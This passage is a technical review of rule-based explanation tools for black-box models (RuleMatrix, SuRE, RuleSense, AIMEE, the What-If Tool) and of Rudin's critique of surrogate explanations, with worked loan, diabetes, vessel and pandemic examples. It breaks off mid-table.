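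To the left of the grid, a vertical band represents the cases that no rule has covered yet. At each row, the cases that the rule covers branch off and the band narrows. The width of each branch shows the rule's coverage, and the narrowing band shows that each rule applies only to cases the earlier rules did not cover.

To the right of the grid, separate marks show how well each rule matches the model and how accurate the model is. A ring gives the rule's fidelity for the cases it covers, in green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below that. Beside it, a bar shows the model's predictions for the same cases, with stripes on the wrong ones. Suppose a rule covers 40 loan applicants, the ring shows 95% and a quarter of the bar is striped. The rule then matches the model for 38 applicants, and the model is wrong about ten. The analyst can rely on the rule to describe the model but should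 distrust the model's predictions for similar applicants. If the ring is red and the bar has no stripes, the model is right about these applicants, but the rule describes its predictions poorly.

Users can collapse rules that have low coverage or low confidence, restrict the display to certain cases, or enter their own case and see which rule applies. These filters matter because RuleMatrix gives every rule its own row, which *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) says could be a problem when there are many rules. Ming and colleagues say that the display can hold over 100 rules and 30 features, but they checked its readability only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 features. Work on RuleSense, a later tool, involved thousands of rules.

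### Finding a network's weak spot: diabetes

Ming and colleagues used RuleMatrix to improve a neural network that predicts diabetes. The data describe 768 women of Pima heritage by eight features, including age, blood glucose, body mass index (BMI) and a score for family history. The team trained the network ten times on data from 576 of the women and tested it on the other 192. Average test accuracy was 72.4%, and the best network reached 74.0%.

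From a trained network they extracted 22 rules with a fidelity of 91%. The first rule predicts diabetes when glucose is above 176. The next four predict good health with a probability above 98%, and from these they concluded that the network rarely predicts diabetes for women who are under 32 and have a BMI below 36.5. They were most worried about women with diabetes whom the network classified as healthy, because this error delays treatment. They therefore used the filters to remove the groups that seemed easy to classify:

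| Women in the display | Number | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 576 | 79% |
| Over 32, glucose between 108 and 137 | 74 | 62% |
| Also BMI of at least 27 and family history score of at most 1.18 | 62 | 56% |

The network correctly classified roughly 35 of the last 62 women, little better than chance. Many of its errors were missed cases of diabetes. Ming and colleagues added 31 extra copies of cases from this group to the training data and trained the network ten more times. Average test accuracy rose to 75.5%, and the best network reached 78.6%.

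The rise in average accuracy amounts to about six more women classified correctly in a test set of 192. The standard error for an accuracy of 75% on 192 people is about three percentage points, as large as the gain, although testing the same women before and after makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that suggests. Ming and colleagues do not report what happens if they add 31 copies of randomly chosen cases, so the gain may have little to do with the group they found. They also report only overall accuracy, which does not show whether the new networks miss fewer cases of diabetes. The table is the stronger result, because it shows that they used the display to find a describable group of patients for whom the network was nearly useless.

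### Testing with students

Nine people aged 22 to 30 tested RuleMatrix. Six were graduate students in computer science, and three of the nine had worked on research projects related to machine learning. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, they completed 12 tasks using 20 rules extracted from a network trained on the diabetes data. The tasks included finding the rule with the largest coverage, choosing the rule under which the network was most likely to be wrong, and predicting the network's output for a given patient. Participants took just under 15 minutes on average. Some tasks had two parts, and participants got 120 of 126 answers right. Two of the errors came from confusing 29 < *x* with *x* < 29 in the written answer options.

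These results show that people who are used to technical charts can read this one after a short introduction. Ming and colleagues designed it for domain experts who know little about machine learning, but they acknowledge that they had not fully validated it with such experts. The tasks also didn't require the medical judgement a doctor would need to notice when a rule makes no clinical sense and to decide whether to follow the network for a particular patient. No group in the study read the same rules as text, so the study can't show that the grid is better. Di Castro and Bertini's five test users were also master's and doctoral students with experience in machine learning.

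### SuRE: short rules from a forest

A decision tree has a different weakness from a list. All its rules start by testing the feature at the root, even where that feature is irrelevant, so the tree often needs long rules to copy a complex model. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by taking rules from many trees.

SuRE first sorts the values of each feature into a few bins, by default low, medium and high, so that a rule can refer to "low savings" instead of an exact amount. It then trains a random forest of 100 trees on the black box's outputs. Because each tree uses a random sample of the cases and random selections of the features, the forest contains many different combinations of conditions.

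The software then goes down each tree from the root until it reaches a node that meets the minimum coverage, minimum confidence and maximum number of conditions set by the user. It turns the path to that node into a rule and ignores the nodes further down. One of those nodes might have higher confidence, but its rule would be longer and cover fewer cases.

This produces a large pool of overlapping rules. To select from it, SuRE repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered. Suppose there are 1,000 loan applicants, and rule A covers 400 of them, rule B covers 350 and rule C covers 200. SuRE picks A first. If A already covers 300 of B's applicants and 20 of C's, B would add 50 and C would add 180, so SuRE picks C next even though C covers the fewest applicants overall. It stops when every remaining rule would add less than 0.5% of the cases that the pool can cover (five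 applicants in this example, if the pool covers everybody).

Finally, SuRE joins the selected rules into a single tree, in which rules that start with the same conditions share a branch. In the *feature-aligned tree*, each feature has its own column, as in RuleMatrix, and each row adds one condition. For example, the first row might contain nodes for low savings and long duration, and a line from the low-savings node down to the duration column would add a second condition. A node's size shows its coverage, its colours show how the cases are divided between the classes, and shading marks the cases the black box got wrong. Users can also read the rules as a plain or indented list.

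### Comparing SuRE with a single decision tree

Yuan and colleagues compared SuRE with a single surrogate decision tree on ten datasets. They held both to the same requirements, including a minimum confidence of 85%, and varied the maximum length of a rule from one to ten conditions. On most datasets, SuRE covered all the cases with very short rules, often with at most two conditions, while the single tree needed much longer rules to cover as many. SuRE generally used more rules, but about 15 were enough on every dataset except one on obesity, which has seven classes.

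The comparison measures the number of rules, their length and how many cases they cover, but not the fidelity of the whole set. SuRE's rules can overlap, so two of them may give different outcomes for the same applicant, and Yuan and colleagues treat each rule as a separate description of one group. They built the rules from the black box's training data, so the results also don't show how well the rules describe new cases.

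SuRE still has to trade fidelity against simplicity, but part of the loss appears as lower coverage. When Yuan and colleagues raised the minimum confidence to 90%, coverage fell sharply on all ten datasets because too few short rules in the forest met that threshold. Unlike a rule list, which applies a default rule to any remaining case, even if the resulting prediction is poor, SuRE leaves some cases without a prediction. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) describes a rule-based surrogate that treats an uncovered case as a failure and updates its rules in response.

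### What volunteers and bank staff did with SuRE

Yuan and colleagues tested the feature-aligned tree with 24 students who had experience of machine learning. The students were given a set of rules about loan defaults and had to work out what a node meant or find a node that matched a description. They answered 233 of 240 questions correctly. Nearly all agreed that the tasks were easy, though far more agreed strongly about interpreting nodes (87.5%) than about finding them (37.5%).

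Like RuleMatrix, SuRE was not compared with another display. Yuan and colleagues do cite an earlier controlled experiment, by Yuan, Nov and Bertini, on the main idea the two tools share, which is aligning features in columns. Alignment helped people read rules faster but had little effect on their accuracy.

Seven people from a banking company then used the full system in online sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. Six were data scientists or researchers and one was a software engineer. Their task was to explore a model of loan defaults and report on how it behaved, while saying aloud what they wanted to know. Yuan and colleagues collected 63 questions and sorted 53 of them into seven types:

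| What participants wanted | Questions | Support in SuRE |
|---|---|---|
| Find rules with certain properties | 11 | Full |
| Find the features that matter | 6 | Full |
| Learn how a feature affects the outcome | 11 | Full |
| Learn what leads to a given outcome | 10 | Full |
| Learn what leads to errors | 3 | Partial |
| See what happens if a threshold in a rule changes | 6 | None |
| Generate a new set of rules | 6 | Full |

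Participants almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even when longer rules were on the screen. If that is typical, readers don't benefit from much of the fidelity that long rules add, and SuRE's emphasis on short rules is sensible. No set of rules could then convey to readers a pattern that depends on five features together.

Participants kept switching among the three views, although the researchers had expected each person to settle on one. They used the plain list to read complete rules, the indented list to find rules with the same first condition, and the feature-aligned tree for the widest range of questions. Those who knew about lending mostly tested hunches, while the others explored whatever stood out. Both groups often wanted to write their own rules, which SuRE did not allow. Yuan and colleagues recorded what the participants asked and how they worked, but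 did not check whether the participants' conclusions about the model were correct.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) rejects explaining a black box with a second model when decisions seriously affect people's lives. She makes two arguments against it.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely would be the same as the black box, and nobody would need the original. Any useful explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and she argues that people cannot trust explanations that are wrong one time in ten. Tools can reduce this problem by showing the outputs of both the rules and the model for an applicant, so that users can ignore the rules when the two disagree. The rings in RuleMatrix show such disagreement for groups of cases.

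Her other argument is harder to answer. Even a surrogate that agrees with the model almost everywhere may use different features, and so give the right outputs for reasons that the model does not have. Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone who rents their home and ignores age, and that most young applicants rent:

| | Rents: model refuses | Owns: model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 290 | 10 |
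| 25 or over | 10 | 690 |

The rule IF age is under 25 THEN refuse matches the model for 980 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 98%. An auditor who relied on it would accuse the lender of discriminating by age. A 24-year-old tenant might wait a year, reapply and get another refusal.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial program that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that the scores do not seem to be a linear function of the inputs, and that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

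The artificial cases in RuleMatrix would not expose the mistake about age. They follow the training data, so young home owners would be about as rare among them as among the real applicants. If the data contained no young home owners and age were recorded as a category, RuleMatrix would never create any.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that people can exploit this weakness deliberately. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, along with three surrogates that had nearly the same fidelity, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of the surrogates:

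| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race and gender, plus relevant criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with relevant criminal history but no race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. They occurred even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity. If two features always have the same value, a surrogate that uses one in place of the other will always match the model's predictions. This contradicts Rudin's claim that perfect fidelity is impossible, but it strengthens her case.

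In another test, six other students could request different explanations of the bail model, including separate rules for each race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. Interaction can therefore keep people from being deceived, at least when they suspect the right feature. SuRE would help less here, because its users can filter the rules that the algorithm has chosen but cannot request a rule about race if the algorithm chose none.

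Surrogates can also use the wrong features when nobody intends to deceive. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods for turning random forests into simpler models, on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 benchmark datasets. The methods that best matched the forest's predictions did not necessarily use the same variables as the forest. In the classification simulations, picking the most typical tree in the forest gave the closest match in variables. The comparison did not include RuleMatrix or SuRE, but like most of the methods tested, both learn only from a model's outputs.

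A surrogate with high fidelity may also fail to reproduce the black box's advantage over simpler models. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found this with some surrogates fitted to neural networks that predict quantities. In several cases, these surrogates predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending equally well. In her experience, complex models are seldom much more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. This could be tested on the diabetes data, because the algorithm that learned RuleMatrix's rules could also have learned rules from the actual diagnoses. Ming and colleagues do not report how accurate such a list would be. Predicting that no woman in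 the test set had diabetes would have been right for 134 of the 192, and the average network was right for about 139, so even a readable model that did no better than that simple prediction would have been only slightly less accurate than the network.

### Replies to Rudin

Some replies to Rudin question whether readable models can replace black boxes. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can make an existing system readable, so a surrogate may be the only option for people who cannot replace the model they deal with. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, so both sides may be right about different kinds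 of data. But RuleMatrix and SuRE are made for such tables, and Ming and colleagues say that their method does not suit images or speech. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for the kind of data these tools handle, provided the lender or hospital can choose its own model.

*No silver bullet* questions whether readable models explain themselves. A decision tree might refuse a loan by the path "savings under 100 euros, duration over 36 months" and also refuse every loan over 36 months to people with higher savings. The condition on savings is then irrelevant to the refusal, but someone who reads only that path would not know this. The article recommends computing explanations for readable models too, which software can do quickly and exactly for trees and rule lists. Still, the reader of the tree is misinterpreting conditions that belong to the model, whereas the rule about age in the lender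 example is not part of the model.

Others defend inexact explanations by comparing them with scientific idealisations, such as ignoring friction in a physics problem. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a surrogate can give people adequate understanding even if it does not match the model perfectly or compute its answers in a similar way. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science does not require strict truth, but wants to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. The comparison works best when people know what the idealisation leaves out. A physicist who ignores friction can estimate its effect, but the law students did not know that the rules they read left out race, and they could not have learned this from the fidelity of 98.2%.

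*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) appeals to the practical benefits of these explanations. It argues that people already rely on human experts, whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached a judgement. It cites an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system also highlighted parts of the X-ray, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. The X-ray experiment tested highlighted images, not rules, and does not show that a surrogate uses the same features as the model. A doctor who only wants to know when to overrule a model may not need such evidence, but an auditor checking for discrimination does, as does an applicant who wants to know what to change.

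*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) proposes improving post-hoc explanations and validating them systematically instead of abandoning them. For rules, that would mean measuring fidelity on cases where correlated features suggest different predictions. The rule about age has a fidelity of 98% over all 1,000 applicants but 0% among the 20 who are young owners or older tenants.

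## Checking thousands of extracted rules for faulty logic: RuleSense

A surrogate's rules can rest on features that the black box ignores. A random forest doesn't need a surrogate, because every path from root to leaf in its trees is already a rule that the model uses. But a forest has far too many rules to read. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) presents RuleSense, a method and prototype for finding the rules that make no sense to someone who knows the subject.

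An analyst can check the rules for faulty logic without data to test them on. Someone who knows ships can see that a rule is wrong if it classifies a vessel moving at 20 km/h as anchored. An outside auditor could therefore use RuleSense when the model's owner keeps the data secret. To find out how deleting a rule affects accuracy, the analyst needs labelled data, meaning cases with known correct answers.

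The main example is a forest that recognises what a fishing vessel is doing from a segment of its track. Its four classes are moving forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, and anchoring. Of its nine features, four describe the vessel's speed, three the shape of its track and two its distance from the nearest port. The forest has 100 trees and classified 99.33% of 4,798 test segments correctly. Its paths make 9,939 distinct rules, which contain 56,838 conditions according to the team's earlier slides (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, *Does the Model Think as We Expect?*, 2025). Reading every rule, at 30 seconds each, would take about 83 hours.

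### The overview

RuleSense starts with a heatmap that summarises all the rules. Each class has its own block, with a row for each feature. Suppose 1,000 rules predict anchoring and 800 of them have a condition on minimum speed. In the row for minimum speed, a grey bar represents the 1,000 rules and a blue bar covers four fifths of it. The software also divides the range of minimum speeds into equal intervals (ten in the vessel example) and draws a cell for each beside the bars. The darker the cell, the more rules allow speeds in that interval. A second layout has a block for each feature and a row for each class, which makes it easier to compare classes.

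Most of these patterns agreed with what the analyst knew about fishing. Rules for anchoring mostly had very low speeds, and rules for forward movement had higher speeds and straighter tracks. Trawling had no dark cells, which fits the variety of ways vessels trawl.

The model uses the logarithm of minimum port distance, so the left half of the scale represents distances under one kilometre. This explained why the rules for anchoring mostly used the middle and upper part of the range, which had looked wrong at first because anchored vessels should be near a port. An analyst who didn't know about the logarithm might have reported a fault that the model does not have.

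### Contradictory and redundant rules

Before looking for implausible rules, Andrienko and colleagues removed those that failed two automatic tests. Both tests use a definition from *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023), in which one rule covers another if every case that could meet the second rule's conditions would also meet the first's. When this happens, the two rules contradict each other if their outcomes differ, and the narrower rule is redundant if their outcomes are the same.

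With *C*(*R*) for the set of possible cases that meet the conditions of rule *R*, and *y*(*R*) for its outcome, two rules contradict each other when

$$C(R_2)\subset C(R_1)\quad\text{and}\quad y(R_1)\neq y(R_2)$$

Here are four invented rules from the lender's forest:

| Rule | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Duration over 36 months | Bad risk |
| B | Duration over 48 months, savings over 1,000 euros | Good risk |
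| C | Duration over 48 months, age under 25 | Bad risk |
| D | Duration over 24 months, savings over 5,000 euros | Good risk |

Everyone who meets the conditions of B also meets those of A, but the outcomes differ, so A and B contradict each other. C is redundant because A already gives the same outcome to everyone C covers. A and D also give different outcomes for some people, such as an applicant with 6,000 euros who wants a 40-month loan. The test does not flag this pair because neither rule contains the other. D also covers 30-month loans, and A also covers people without savings.

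In the vessel forest, the software found 113 contradictory rules, and removing them left accuracy unchanged. It then found 311 redundant rules. Removing those raised accuracy to 99.35%, a gain of one correct answer across 4,798 segments, and left 9,515 rules.

RuleSense can also merge similar rules, using the method of Adilova and colleagues. A merged rule spans the conditions of both originals, and the analyst decides how many exceptions to tolerate. In one example, this reduced a model from 109 rules with 818 conditions to 54 rules with 342. The method needs no data because it checks a merger by counting how many of the original rules covered by the merged rule have the same outcome. GLocalX, by contrast, checks a merger on a batch of cases before accepting it.

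### What a contradiction means in a vote

A and B could not both stand in a rulebook for loan officers, but they can in a random forest because the trees vote. Rapp, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Simplifying Random Forests*, point out that each case meets exactly one rule in every tree, and each of these rules casts a vote. Two rules from the same tree never overlap, so A and B must come from different trees. An applicant who meets both gets one vote for "bad risk" and one for "good risk", so the other 98 trees determine the prediction.

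Many forests average probabilities instead of counting whole votes. *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2021) gives the formula

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}h_t(x)$$

where *T* is the set of trees and *h*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that tree *t* assigns to a class for case *x*. The forest chooses the class with the highest average.

Disagreement between trees is normal under either scheme. Whenever trees disagree about a vessel, that vessel satisfies rules with different outcomes. The 113 contradictory rules therefore account for only a small part of the disagreement in the forest, where one rule's conditions lie entirely inside another's.

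Redundant rules also contribute votes. Suppose the lender's forest had only five trees, and a 23-year-old applicant for a 60-month loan got three votes for "bad risk", two of them from A and C, and two for "good risk". Deleting C as redundant would turn a refusal into a tie. One of the machine-learning experts who assessed RuleSense warned that removing redundant rules could change the probabilities the forest produces.

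Andrienko and colleagues accept much of this. They describe contradictions between rules as signs that the data is ambiguous or the model is unstable in some region, and they advise against deleting rules without labelled data to check the effect. Analysts without such data should use RuleSense only to understand a model.

A single bad rule shows only that one tree would vote the wrong way, so a more direct safety check would examine the whole forest's vote. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that software for solving logic problems can analyse large forests efficiently. Such software could search for any possible track segment with a minimum speed over 10 km/h that the forest would classify as anchoring.

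### Filtering for implausible rules

After the automatic cleaning, the team searched for rules that conflicted with their knowledge of fishing. RuleSense has checkboxes to show only rules that include or omit a feature, and sliders to restrict the range of values. The heatmap updates after each choice and appears next to an unfiltered copy. To check the rules for entering or leaving port, for example, an analyst can hide every rule with a condition on port distance and inspect the rest.

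The team removed six groups of rules and measured accuracy on the test segments:

| Predicted activity | Problem | Rules removed | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering or leaving port | No condition on either port distance | 144 | None |
| Forward movement | No condition on speed, and the vessel may be returning to its start | 2 | None |
| Trawling | Allows minimum speeds of 9.95 km/h or more | 7 | None |
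| Anchoring | No upper limit on speed | 53 | None |
| Entering or leaving port | No limit on minimum port distance | 353 | One more error |
| Entering or leaving port | Vessel stays more than 0.92 km from port | 53 | None |

This left 8,903 rules and an accuracy of 99.33%, the same as the original forest. The one new error was on a segment labelled as entering or leaving port, although the vessel never came closer than 3.7 km. The edited model classified the segment as forward movement, and Andrienko and colleagues suspect the label was wrong.

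A missing feature does not always make a rule implausible. The filter found 23 rules that predict forward movement without a condition on speed, but the team removed only two. The others had acceptable conditions on how quickly the vessel moved away from its starting point, which can replace a speed condition. A feature may also be missing by chance, since the trees in a forest use random selections of features.

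The stable accuracy is weak evidence that the deleted rules were faulty, because forests can lose many rules without losing accuracy. Rapp and colleagues selected rules one at a time from a forest of 100 trees trained on breast cancer data, giving less weight to patients whom earlier rules already covered. With one scoring method, about 20 rules matched the accuracy of the full set. Andrienko and colleagues deleted 612 rules, about 6% of their cleaned set, and do not report what happens after deleting the same number at random.

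Their stronger argument is that an anchoring rule with no speed limit may do no harm on the test segments but still contribute to an error on a vessel unlike any in the training data. This is plausible, but the team did not test the edited forest on such vessels, so the improvement in its logic has no measured benefit yet.

### Counting rules and counting cases

Like the squares in XALIGN, the heatmap shows how many rules use a feature, regardless of how many cases those rules cover. Suppose a tree sorts 1,000 vessel segments with ten rules. One rule uses only speed and covers 910 segments. The other nine add a condition on port distance and cover ten segments each. Port distance appears in nine of the ten rules, so its blue bar is almost full, but the tree uses it for only 9% of the segments.

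Andrienko and colleagues chose to count rules rather than the cases they cover, because coverage depends on the dataset and a dangerous rule may cover very few cases in the data at hand. For example, the seven implausible trawling rules each applied to two to six segments, and their predictions were mostly wrong. A display that sized rules by coverage would have made them almost invisible.

An analyst still needs coverage to decide which implausible rules matter most. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows each rule's coverage and confidence along with an anomaly score. To calculate the score, the tool fits a simple model that predicts a rule's outcome from its conditions. If this model gives the rule's actual outcome a probability of only 10%, the anomaly score is 0.9. Li and colleagues worked with eight experts from banks and trading companies, who wanted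 to see unusual rules because these can reveal flaws in a model.

RuleExplorer's anomaly score flags rules that differ from the forest's other rules, whereas an analyst using RuleSense looks for rules that differ from expert knowledge. If hundreds of rules share the same mistake, like the 353 port rules with no limit on minimum distance, RuleExplorer may not flag any of them. But it can flag an odd combination of conditions that no expert thought to filter for.

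### Treating rules as documents

Filters work well when the analyst already suspects a problem. Andrienko and colleagues use topic modelling to find combinations of conditions that nobody has thought of. This technique finds themes in collections of text, such as newspaper articles in which "goal", "match" and "coach" might often occur together. RuleSense treats each rule as a short document and each condition as a word.

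The software first has to turn numerical conditions into a limited vocabulary. It divides each feature's range into, say, four intervals and records which ones a condition overlaps. The condition "minimum speed of at least 5.145 km/h" overlaps the upper two, so it becomes the word "SpeedMinimum" followed by the code 0011. The software then builds a table *V* with a row for each rule and a column for each word, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

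$$V\approx WH$$

*W* contains the weight of each topic in each rule, and *H* the weight of each word in each topic. The analyst has to choose the number of topics. The team tried 5 to 25 and chose 13, partly because this left relatively few rules only weakly linked to every topic and partly because 13 topics are easier to examine than 20.

One topic combined low speed, a winding track, little movement away from the start and a short distance from port. This topic dominated the rules for anchoring, and no other class was as closely tied to a single topic. Rules for entering or leaving port mostly belonged to topics with short distances from port, as expected, but many belonged to topics with longer distances. This agreed with what the team had found by filtering.

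The encoding can cause two rules with nearly the same logic to end up with different topics. For example, the codes 0011 and 0111 describe overlapping ranges of speed, but the topic model treats them as separate words.

### What a pandemic model had learned

In a second case, Andrienko and colleagues used a forest to learn about the COVID-19 pandemic. The forest predicts the level of disease, from 1 to 4, in Spanish provinces from April 2020 to May 2021. Its inputs are the levels of disease and mobility in the preceding weeks and the number of days since the pandemic began. It was right for 91.45% of 468 test cases.

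The automatic tests removed 43% of its rules, leaving 4,097 of 7,173. Andrienko and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the remaining rules. This omission matters more here than in the vessel case because the tests removed so many votes.

The remaining rules depended mainly on recent disease levels. Mobility mattered less, although nearly all the rules used it. Only 101 had no condition on mobility, and 22 used all six weeks of mobility data. When the team grouped rules by their mobility conditions alone, each group contained a mixture of predictions. Topic modelling also showed that similar sequences of disease levels could lead to predictions of either a rise or a fall.

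About four fifths of the rules had a condition on the number of days since the pandemic began. Such a rule might predict level 4 only between September 2020 and January 2021. It can describe Spain's second wave accurately but would not help to predict another. The heatmap shows this dependence on dates, which cannot be seen from the model's accuracy.

### Neural networks, and editing a model with AIMEE

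RuleSense accepts IF-THEN rules from any source, so an analyst could use it on a neural network after extracting rules with a tool such as RuleMatrix or SuRE. The heatmap, filters and tests would work, but they would examine the extracted rules, which may not use the same features as the network. For example, even if a rule for anchoring has no condition on speed, the network may still take speed into account.

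The analyst can test whether such a rule describes the network's behaviour by running the network on invented high-speed segments that meet the rule's conditions. This requires access to the network but no labelled data. Deleting the rule would change the surrogate but not the network.

AIMEE (AI Model Explorer and Editor) lets developers change a black-box model by editing rules. *AIMEE* (2022), a demonstration paper, explains that the tool shows these rules, which come from a surrogate model. After a user edits them, the software relabels training cases and creates artificial ones to match the edited rules, then retrains the model. It must be able to run the training algorithm but doesn't need access to its inner workings.

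Suppose the lender's model rates loans over 36 months as bad risks for people with few savings, and a new policy raises the limit to 48 months. The developer edits the rule, and AIMEE relabels past applications between the two limits and adds artificial ones. The retrained model should then follow the new policy without needing real data from after the change.

Deleting a rule in RuleSense removes one vote from a forest, and only for cases that meet the rule's conditions. Retraining can change a model's predictions anywhere, including for applicants the developer wasn't considering, so AIMEE compares the old and new models. AIMEE also has a different purpose. A developer using it usually knows what the model should do next, while an analyst using RuleSense is still trying to find out what is wrong.

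### What small evaluations can establish

Four machine-learning experts and an epidemiologist assessed RuleSense from illustrated slides that the team had prepared. One of the machine-learning experts gave a three-hour interview, and the other three answered questions in writing. The epidemiologist took part in a 90-minute online session.

The machine-learning experts found the heatmap and filters useful for checking whether a model relied on reasonable values. One called the heatmap an early warning system. One expert saw contradictions as a sign of biased data, while two thought they were normal in a forest. Topic modelling was hard to understand, and two of the four needed long explanations. One expert objected that RuleSense examines rules in isolation and does not fully capture how the forest combines them.

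The epidemiologist confirmed that the rules reflected the main phases of the pandemic in Spain, but noticed that the model treated each week's disease level as a separate input and had not learned whether cases were rising or falling. They suggested adding the trend as an input, along with travel between provinces, since the model only had data on mobility within them.

Andrienko and colleagues intend RuleSense for domain experts and model reviewers, but the only domain expert in the evaluation needed their help. They conclude that someone without a background in machine learning or visual analytics would probably struggle to use its advanced parts alone. For now, the method suits a domain expert and an analyst working together.

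This kind of evaluation is typical of the field. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on interactive visualisation tools for machine learning, RuleMatrix among them. They chose papers that described how people could use a tool to change a model or its data, and recorded the evidence each one offered:

| Evidence | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Case study of someone using the tool | 52 |
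| Opinions of users | 34 |
| Measurements of how well users performed | 8 |
| At least one change actually made after using the tool | 27 |
| At least one such change made by an expert | 15 |
| Description or measurement of a change's effect | 19 |

Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof. Such a study shows that the tool can help at least once, but showing that it helps in general requires more cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it. They also warn that researchers may unintentionally design a tool around what they already know about a dataset. Researchers seldom report how long they searched before they found a good example.

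By these standards, the vessel case offers stronger evidence than most of the papers, because Andrienko and colleagues made specific changes and measured their effect. But they chose the model, knew the subject from earlier projects and did the analysis themselves. A suitable comparison would be an expert using a simple search program. A few lines of code can list every port rule with no condition on port distance, once someone thinks to look for them. The evaluation does not show whether the heatmap leads people to think of more such checks.

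*AIMEE* (2023) had more participants, 23 in two studies. It reports that they interpreted the rules correctly and described where rules helped and where they did not. Good editing requires correct interpretation, but a developer who understands a rule can still replace it with a worse one.

The epidemiologist's advice would be easier to test. The team could add the trend in cases to the inputs, retrain the forest and see whether it predicts more than 91.45% of the test cases correctly. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show how much the display contributed, since an epidemiologist might have made the same suggestion just from reading the list of inputs.

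## Changing inputs to see what the model does: the What-If Tool

Someone who can run a model can also learn about it by inventing a case and looking at the output. In September 2018, Google released the What-If Tool for such experiments as part of TensorBoard, the dashboard that explAIner also extends. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tool works and what people found with it.

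The tool needs a trained model and a sample of cases, but not access to the model's internals. On an ordinary laptop, it can handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data or 2,000 small images. The data display keeps records in the computer's memory, so people can use it with confidential data that they aren't allowed to send to a server.

### A puzzle about capital gains

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool on US census data. They compare two models that predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year, a neural network and a simple linear classifier, on 500 people. The tool first plots each person as a dot, with the network's score on one axis and the linear model's on the other. The models agree about people near the diagonal, so an analyst looking for disagreements can start with the dots far from it.

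One such dot represents a person with a capital gain (profit from selling assets such as shares) of $3,411. The linear model predicts a high income, but the network predicts a low one because its score of 0.336 is below the threshold of 0.5. When the analyst changes the capital gain to $20,000 and reruns the models, the network's score rises to 0.991. It looks as if larger capital gains simply raise the network's score.

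The analyst can also ask for the nearest counterfactual, which in this tool is always a real person from the loaded data. Here the counterfactual is slightly younger, works more hours a week and has a capital gain of zero. The longer hours might explain why this person has a higher predicted income despite the smaller capital gain, which seems to contradict the result of the edit.

A partial dependence plot resolves this by showing how each model's score changes when only the capital gain varies. By default, the tool draws the curve for the selected person, but it can also show the average over everyone. The linear model's score only rises as the gain increases. The network's score dips for small gains, where it is lower than for no gain, and is high for large gains. The selected person's gain is in that dip, so moving it in either direction raises the network's score.

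The tool's summary of the data suggests why the network learned this. About 90% of the people have a capital gain of zero, and the rest have gains of up to 100,000. A zero is therefore a weak predictor of income, and the network has learned to mostly ignore it. It associates small gains with low income and large gains with high income.

An analyst could easily miss the dip. The tool calculates the curve at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If these are 0 and 100,000, the second value is about 11,100, so the curve skips the small gains. Users can set a narrower range, but they first have to suspect that there is a dip there.

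### How the tool measures similarity

To find the nearest counterfactual, the tool calculates a distance between the selected person and everyone who gets the other prediction. For two people *a* and *b*, the default distance is

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{j\ \text{numerical}}\frac{|a_j-b_j|}{\sigma_j}+\sum_{j\ \text{categorical}}p_j\,\mathbf{1}\left[a_j\neq b_j\right]$$

where *σ*ⱼ is the standard deviation of feature *j* in the loaded data, and *p*ⱼ is the probability that two people picked at random have the same value for it. Dividing by the standard deviation makes years, hours and dollars comparable.

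This example uses two invented people, Ana and Ben. It assumes standard deviations of 14 years, 12 hours and 7,500 dollars, and ten equally common occupations. For sex, the calculation uses the 339 men and 161 women in Google's sample.

| Feature | Ana | Ben | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
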